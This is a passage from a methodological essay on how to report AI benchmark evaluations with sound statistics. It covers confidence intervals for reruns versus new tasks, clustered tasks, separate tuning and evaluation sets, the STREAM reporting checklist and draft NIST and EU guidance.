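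Appendix 3 of that chapter covers model evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science summarises it as requiring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that no other factor, such as a faulty grader, explains the result. External validity means that test results carry over to real-world conditions.

These requirements roughly match the three kinds of claim. A faulty grader makes the record of what the model did inaccurate, reproducibility concerns reruns, and external validity concerns tasks outside the test. But external validity requires more than a good interval for new tasks, because real work may differ from every task in the population that the evaluator sampled.

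The appendix also covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, matched to the abilities of people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. These methods include changing how much computing the model uses while it answers. The institute's examples of what developers report include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pass@5 result and a single-attempt score measure different quantities, so a report has to state which one it gives.

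In the United States, NIST announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that under the draft, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. The International Network was still citing the draft in July.

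Princeton University asked for a change in the final version, arguing that accuracy is not enough as an objective and that evaluators should also aim to measure reliability. If evaluators followed a guide that covered only mean accuracy, their reports on the hypothetical models Steady and Erratic would be identical.

The International Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide advises running each task several times, using a power analysis where possible to choose the number of tasks, and reporting a measure of uncertainty. It largely excludes tests of AI agents, although many of its practices apply to them. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members were still discussing open questions about agents when they met in Seoul.

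The fourth document, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information must appear in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

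The last two documents differ in what they ask for:

| Detail | International Network guide | STREAM checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | A precise definition of the ability to be measured | The ability, and the threat it relates to |
| Task population | Scope, exclusions and relevance to real use | Major limits on relevance to the threat |
| Number of tasks | Chosen by power analysis where possible | Stated, with the method of choosing any subset |
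| Groups of tasks | Varied tasks, but no count of groups | No count of groups |
| Runs | Several per task, documented | Number stated |
| How runs were combined | Method documented | Representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum |
| Interval | Standard error, confidence interval or credible interval | Uncertainty measures |
| Tuning data kept apart | Yes, with a three-way split | No criterion |
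| Attempt budget | Reasoning effort reported, and a warning that pass@k depends on k | Elicitation described in enough detail |
| Meaning of the result | Out of scope | Scores that would show the ability is present or absent |

Groups are easy to overlook. One of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers describes a test of 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors. A reader might treat this as a sample of 288 independent steps, which would give a score of 70% a margin of ±5 points for new tasks. If the steps in each question always passed or failed together, the correct margin would be ±13 points.

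The best score from several runs also needs care, because it rises with the number of runs. If scores on the whole benchmark vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points around an average of 64%, the best of five runs will typically be about 66%, and the best of 50 about 68.5%. A developer who reports only the best score could raise it by rerunning the test.

Both guides largely leave out studies of human uplift, although McCaslin and colleagues discuss them briefly in an appendix. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide to such studies for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term.) Another NIST draft is more useful to a company that wants to test AI on its own tasks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method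 for building tests around an organisation's own objectives.

### An interval without a claim

The International Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guide. It asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, and says this definition limits the claims they can make. But it doesn't tell them how to choose between an interval for a rerun and one for new tasks, or ask them to say which one they calculated.

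Two evaluators could therefore follow all of the guide's advice, analyse the same passes and fails, and publish intervals of very different widths. In the earlier example with 100 tasks and ten runs each, one could report 60% ± 1.8 points and the other 60% ± 8.0. Each is a correct confidence interval for some claim. The guide's intended users work for businesses and governments deciding whether to adopt a model. Those clients will probably read either interval as a forecast for their own tasks, which is a mistake with the narrow interval and optimistic even with the wide one.

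NIST's AI 800-3 report already distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, a distinction missing from the Network's guide. Adding one line to the guide that asks evaluators to name the sampling unit beside every interval would mostly fix this.

For full credit on interpretation under the STREAM criteria, a developer must also state which scores would indicate that a worrying ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test. It must say what evidence would prove its overall conclusion wrong, and describe any notable disagreement about the results.

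Even so, a stated pass mark can leave the decision rule unclear. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. If the test had 48 independent questions and the model answered 26 correctly, it would score 54%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on its accuracy on new questions would be 66%. That bound would fall below 60% only if the model answered 23 or fewer correctly. The example partly allows for this uncertainty, since its pass mark is the score of human novices on a test that is meant to be easier than real laboratory work. A report should still say whether the developer compares the score or its upper bound with the pass mark.

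Preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before they collect data, would stop a developer from choosing the claim after seeing both intervals. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice. For a threshold decision, the developer would preregister the claim, the sampling unit and the bound to compare with the threshold.

### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

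Evaluators often try several prompts and settings before they settle on one. If they choose the best on the same tasks that produce the final score, some of that score will be luck. Suppose a model is run once with each of 20 equally good prompts on the 100 tasks in the earlier example, where its true average is 60%. The best prompt will score about 65% because of ordinary variation between runs.

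The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically the other 20% to 30%, for the final score only.

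Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. Tasks that share a passage or a template should all go in the same set, or the evaluator may tune the prompt to material that reappears in the final test.

This protection widens the interval. Out of 500 tasks, only 100 to 150 would be in the evaluation set. For a score of 60% with one run per task, the margin for new tasks would grow from ±4.3 points with all 500 to between ±7.8 and ±9.6. The International Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator with 2,000 tasks could therefore use 200 for tuning and keep 1,800 for the score.

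On a small benchmark, an evaluator can split the tasks in half, tune the prompt on each half in turn and test it on the other. Every task then counts toward the final score, and none is scored with a prompt that was tuned on it. The two rounds of tuning may produce different prompts, so the report should state that the average score measures the tuning method rather than any single prompt.

### What reports leave out

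*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmark papers mentioned earlier, found that only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. That figure includes tests of any kind, so probably even fewer papers showed whether a difference between models would hold on new tasks.

The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, but safety decisions depend more on the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin and colleagues found that these reports often omit basic details of method. Some developers change a published benchmark without clearly explaining how. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, that replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This may improve the test, but it also changes the task population, so readers can't compare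 the score with results on the original. Other reports describe a model as above the human average without stating how expert the humans were.

Outsiders can apply the STREAM criteria without a developer's help because the criteria assess only the published report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied them to three leading developers' reports from spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so they are a useful baseline for later ones.

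A good grade on STREAM doesn't mean that the evaluation was good. McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can comply even if its tests or conclusions are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. A total grade can also hide the absence of the details that matter most here, uncertainty and the number of runs, because they share one criterion. About 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a typical evaluation, since some are alternatives to each other, so with equal weights a report that omitted both details would lose only about 4% of the points.

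### One result in three sentences

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, four on each of 50 company reports. Model X tries every question five times and passes 640 of the 1,000 runs. The between-task variance B is 0.16 and the within-task variance W is 0.07. The average results of two questions about the same report have a correlation of one-third, which gives a design effect of 2.

For a rerun of the same questions, the variance of the score is 0.07/1,000 and the margin is ±1.6 points. For questions about new company reports, the variance is 2 × (0.16 + 0.07/5)/200 and the margin is ±8.2 points. The evaluator could report the result like this:

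> In March 2026, Model X passed 640 of 1,000 runs (64%) on Benchmark Y, with five runs on each of 200 questions, one fixed prompt and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. Its estimated average score over repeated runs of the same 200 questions with the same set-up is 64% (95% confidence interval 62% to 66%, with the run as the sampling unit). Its estimated average score on new questions about similar company reports is also 64% (95% confidence interval 56% to 72%, with the company report as the sampling unit and the 50 reports in the benchmark treated as a random sample).

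The first sentence gives the number of runs and describes 64% as the share of runs that passed, so readers can't mistake it for the share of questions that Model X passed at least once or on all five runs. With these variances, those shares might have been 77% (154 questions) and 51% (102 questions). The wording also prevents the evaluator from presenting the more flattering figure as the score, for example by claiming that Model X "solved 77% of the benchmark".

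The second sentence keeps readers from treating small changes as progress. If a new version of Model X scored 65% on the same questions, the difference could easily be chance. The interval from 62% to 66% is for the long-run average. The score from another set of five runs would vary more, by about ±2.3 points around the first result. The phrase "the same 200 questions" also keeps readers from quoting the narrow interval as evidence of the model's general ability.

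The third sentence matters most for a decision. A buyer might require a 60% success rate on new questions. The rerun interval lies entirely above 60%, but the interval for new questions does not, so the evidence is inconclusive. Pooling all 1,000 runs would give an interval from 61% to 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the model had met the requirement. The third sentence also limits the claim to "similar company reports", which rules out a statement such as "Model X can do 64% of financial analysis".

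If the evaluator had run each question only once, the report would have to give an upper limit on the margin in the second sentence or leave that claim out. The evaluator should also add a note on tuning, such as "the evaluators chose the prompt using 300 other questions".

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Developers with little time can still write fuller reports. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their reporting criteria and found that many need only a few sentences. They acknowledge that teams prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, but see this as a reason for a common checklist, since hurried teams make more mistakes. The evaluator already has the numbers of tasks, groups and runs, so reporting them takes no extra work.

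The objection is stronger when a standard requires more testing. Running a long agent task several times can be expensive, and the International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. To support a claim about new tasks, an evaluator should usually add tasks from more sources before rerunning the same ones, for the reasons given earlier.

To limit the burden under the EU Code, the European Commission accepts a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A simple test could meet that condition for a weak model that fails every task, but ten failures out of ten would not be enough, because the upper bound on the success rate would still be 26%.

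Secrecy is a more serious problem for tests about weapons. A detailed example question could help someone who wants to do harm, and so might a list of topics on which the model succeeds. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out such details without losing points if they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. In their sample question, they hide the pathogen's name and the steps of the protocol but still state that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

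Most of the data needed to calculate an interval is harmless to publish. A developer could publish a table with one row per task, giving the task's code number, a code for its group, the number of runs and the number of passes. Readers could then calculate the intervals for a rerun and for new tasks, and compare two models task by task, without seeing any questions.

Such a table can't show what the tasks are about or how well they represent the danger, so readers have to trust someone who has seen the tasks. NIST could serve as that reviewer through its blind-testing programme, but the programme's first tasks don't cover weapons, and NIST would need its own experts to judge whether a secret set of weapons questions was representative.

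A third objection is that an interval looks more scientific than it is. The range from 56% to 72% assumes random sampling, which is rare, and some readers will think it covers all the uncertainty.

Leaving out the interval would make this worse, because "64%" alone looks more precise than "56% to 72%". It is better to state the assumption in the same sentence as the interval, as the example does, and round to whole percentages. If nobody can describe the task population even roughly, the evaluator should report the record and the interval for a rerun, and say that the results don't support a numerical estimate for other tasks.
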